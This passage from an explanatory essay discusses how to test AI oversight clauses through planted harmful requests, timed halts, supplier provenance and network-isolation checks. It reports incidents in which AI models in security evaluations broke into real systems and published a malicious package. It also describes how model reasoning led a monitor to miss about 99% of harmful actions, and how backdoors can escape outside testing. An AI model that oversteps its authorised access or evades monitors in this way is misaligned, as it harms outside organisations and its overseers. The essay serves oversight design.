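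Testing a person's awareness directly is no easier. Psychologists have tests for unconscious bias, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that researchers still dispute how well the best-known test predicts behaviour, and this dispute could weaken the test as legal evidence. Records of overseers' decisions are more useful.

**Planting harmful requests.** A company can produce such records by mixing harmful requests with routine ones. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, proposes planting prohibited or ambiguous requests and measuring how many the reviewers correctly reject, how long they take and their workload. Suppose the software company plants 40 harmful merges among 2,000 ordinary ones and uses a safeguard to stop the planted ones from going through. If reviewers approve six of the harmful merges, the observed rate of wrongful approval is 15%,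 with a 95% upper bound of about 27%. As with the broker's 100 ordinary tasks, the company should also count how many ordinary merges the reviewers wrongly reject.

The timing of the planted requests affects the test result. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes how a reviewer who has approved 300 harmless actions is likely to approve a harmful one without reading it. In its demonstration, safety was highest when the software sent people only some of the agent's actions. A company that plants its requests when reviewers have little else to review will therefore probably overestimate how well they catch harmful actions.

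Reviewers may also become less careful over months. *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study of people who review code written by AI agents, found that approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among reviewers of GitHub's Copilot and by 3.8 points among reviewers of another agent, Devin. Among reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65% approved more often. Better code could explain some of the rise, but the reviewers also put less effort into their comments, which fits habituation better. The company should therefore repeat the test every few months.

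It should also plant some of the requests before the automated monitor that selects what people see. If the monitor passes on 60% of harmful actions and reviewers reject 85% of those, the two together stop only 51%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates that less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity at such companies reaches dedicated human safety reviewers. Outside testers have planted failures to check the AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

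**Timing a halt.** Article 14 also calls for a stop button or something similar. Raftari recommends comparing the shortest time in which an agent could do harm with the time needed to raise an alert and stop the agent, under a realistic workload. Suppose the alert takes 40 seconds, the reviewer's decision three minutes and the shutdown 20 seconds, for a total of four minutes. If the agent can publish a release in 90 seconds, the halt comes too late, and the software has to hold the release until someone approves it.

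Neither test shows that people will judge well in a real emergency. A planted request has a known right answer and rejecting it does no harm, whereas in a real emergency the signs may be ambiguous and stopping may ruin a week's work. In June 2026, according to Raftari, OpenAI's monitoring detected agents scanning for ways into other machines during a security evaluation, but the evaluation continued. In July, agents in these evaluations broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A timed halt could have gone perfectly the week before without revealing that people would see a warning and carry on.

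Clauses about institutions often require activities that are easy to count but hard to evaluate. The Cloud Security Alliance requires independent audits "at least annually", which is easy to check, but a shallow audit meets that wording as well as a thorough one. A company could leave a known fault in a test copy of its system and see whether the auditor finds it. This would give some evidence of the auditor's skill, but not of whether managers act on the findings.

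For accountability, Raftari proposes that a named person approve what an agent may do, know how the company monitors it, have a practical way to stop it, and accept responsibility for investigating and repairing any harm. The company can check some of this with a drill, such as phoning the named person on a Sunday and asking for the test agent to be stopped. A drill cannot establish whether that person will accept responsibility after a costly failure.

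### Evidence that a supplier holds

Suppose the provider of the CV screener builds its next version on a language model bought from a vendor. The provider can examine the 40,000 shortlisting records it uses for its own training, but not the text the vendor trained the model on. It would therefore struggle to show that all the training data behind its product is representative and largely free of errors.

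The provider can ask for a provenance record and a contract that gives it notice of changes and a right to audit. RAND's *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* recommends checking provenance because developers can only partly patch many weaknesses in AI systems. But a provenance record might list a website as a source without showing that somebody planted misleading text on it. An audit would also reveal little if the vendor's records are poor.

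The provider can also test the model from outside, for example by submitting 10,000 invented CVs and looking for odd rankings. This could reveal a broad bias, but would probably miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is an unusual phrase that none of the CVs contains, the test cannot detect the backdoor. Rerunning a fixed set of 500 CVs every week would help to show whether the vendor had changed the model, unless the change did not affect those 500 rankings.

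Other questions concern the supplier's legal position rather than the model's behaviour. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) compared its audit categories with the twelve risk areas in NIST's guidance on generative AI. The categories covered seven areas directly and four partially, leaving intellectual property as a gap. Part of that area is testable, such as whether a model reveals confidential information, but the taxonomy treats copyright and patent questions as outside what a system audit can measure. A tester can show that a model reproduces a page of a novel, but would need to see the supplier's contracts to determine whether it had a licence.

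A better contract with one vendor doesn't help when the evidence is spread among many organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for the Australian government in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. They found that when agents from different organisations interact, the available controls shift away from what any single organisation can do and towards shared rules and public infrastructure. If the broker's assistant starts negotiating claims with other insurers' agents, the broker can test its own assistant and the messages it receives, but it can't inspect the agents that sent them.

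### Harm without an attacker

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) notes that ATLAS focuses on attackers and largely leaves out unfairness, unintended behaviour, and drift, in which a model gets worse as the world changes. Huwyler sorted 133 incidents reported to a public database in 2025 and classified 36 of them (27%) as unreliable outputs, which are false or illogical answers that nobody induced. The share is approximate because the categories are Huwyler's own and the database contains only reported incidents. The OWASP list covers some of these failures under misinformation.

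A more serious example comes from Anthropic, which published an account in September 2026 of four incidents during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a Claude model was given a fictional target and a hidden piece of information to find, and was told there was no internet access. However, an outside partner had misconfigured the test environments and left them connected to the internet. The models broke into real organisations' systems. One published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Another attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

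No outsider had attacked or manipulated the models, so the catalogues fit awkwardly.

| Entry | What fits | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| AI Supply Chain Compromise (ATLAS) | A model published a malicious package that others installed | ATLAS describes adversaries who attack AI systems, and here an AI system attacked ordinary ones |
| Excessive agency (LLM03:2026) | The models had internet access that the exercises didn't call for | The entry covers the access, but not what the models chose to do with it |
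| Rogue agents (ASI10) | The models attacked systems that nobody had authorised them to touch | They kept to the assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment |

"Rogue agents" comes nearest, but it doesn't help a tester much. As Raftari remarks, the popular label "rogue AI" offers little engineering guidance. The useful control is an old one, network isolation, and Anthropic believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Testing it would have been cheap:

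| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The environment exactly as configured for the exercise, before the model starts |
| Procedure | From the machine the model will use, a script tries to reach 20 outside addresses through every route on the system diagram, then contacts the fictional target |
| Pass criterion | Every outside attempt fails, and the target answers |
| Evidence | A log of each attempt, the configuration and the date |
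| Retest when | Before every run, at intervals during it, and after any change to the network |

The test has to check the connection itself, not the instructions that describe it. Raftari writes that "no internet access" is not a control until somebody measures it. The same check would probably have helped Google, whose Gemini model entered three real organisations' systems in May 2026 through an unintended internet connection. Google said the model stopped each time, though this was after it had gained access.

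The check wouldn't have been enough for OpenAI, whose agents broke through isolation that did exist. An agent can make a hole in an environment after it passes the check, so a red team has to start inside and try to get out. The check would also be irrelevant where internet access is deliberate, as in a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design in that test and still took unauthorised actions. In that case, the control to test would be a network-enforced list of permitted addresses.

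Isolation also doesn't change how a model behaves when isolation fails. When Anthropic disclosed the first three cases in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it considered them closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

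Monitoring is another possible safeguard, and it needs its own test. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews a model's activity afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the package incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A company that tested such a monitor only with openly malicious transcripts would miss this weakness.

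Anthropic's pre-release tests had not included an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no legitimate solution. Anthropic has now added one. A test based on a past incident is worth having, but for harms that involve no attacker, there is no catalogue as developed as ATLAS from which to choose the next test.

### Whether to rewrite the clauses

One response is to rewrite every untestable clause. In the audit's coding scheme, an unenforceable control "requires rewording or removal". *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for standards that turn complex requirements into measurable specifications. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, since a company can always justify its choice afterwards. Small companies without a compliance department suffer most from not knowing what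 the law requires.

The opposing worry is that companies will do what the test measures and neglect the rest. *A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* (2021) reports that hardly any security metric has solid theory or evidence behind it. If the AI Act required reviewers to reject 90% of planted requests, companies would have a reason to plant obvious ones. In the audit, for example, Madhavan and colleagues first judged the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer too vague to enforce, then accepted that a record of the consultation would make it enforceable. An auditor could then check that the consultation took place, but the company may still have ignored the officer's advice.

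The case for rewriting a policy clause as a test is strongest when the test would capture nearly all of the clause's purpose. "The test environment has no internet access" should become a connection test, and "acceptable limits" should become a number with a stated reason. The case is much weaker for human oversight, because a company could pass both the planted-request and timed-halt tests even if its reviewers would freeze in a real emergency.

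If a company could easily pass the proposed test while plainly breaking the original clause, the policy should keep the clause and add the test as partial evidence. The software company might write: "People must oversee the agent effectively. Each quarter we plant 40 harmful requests and time one unannounced halt. We investigate if reviewers approve more than two of the requests or the halt takes over a minute." An auditor who finds that the planted requests were obvious could still fail the company under the first sentence.
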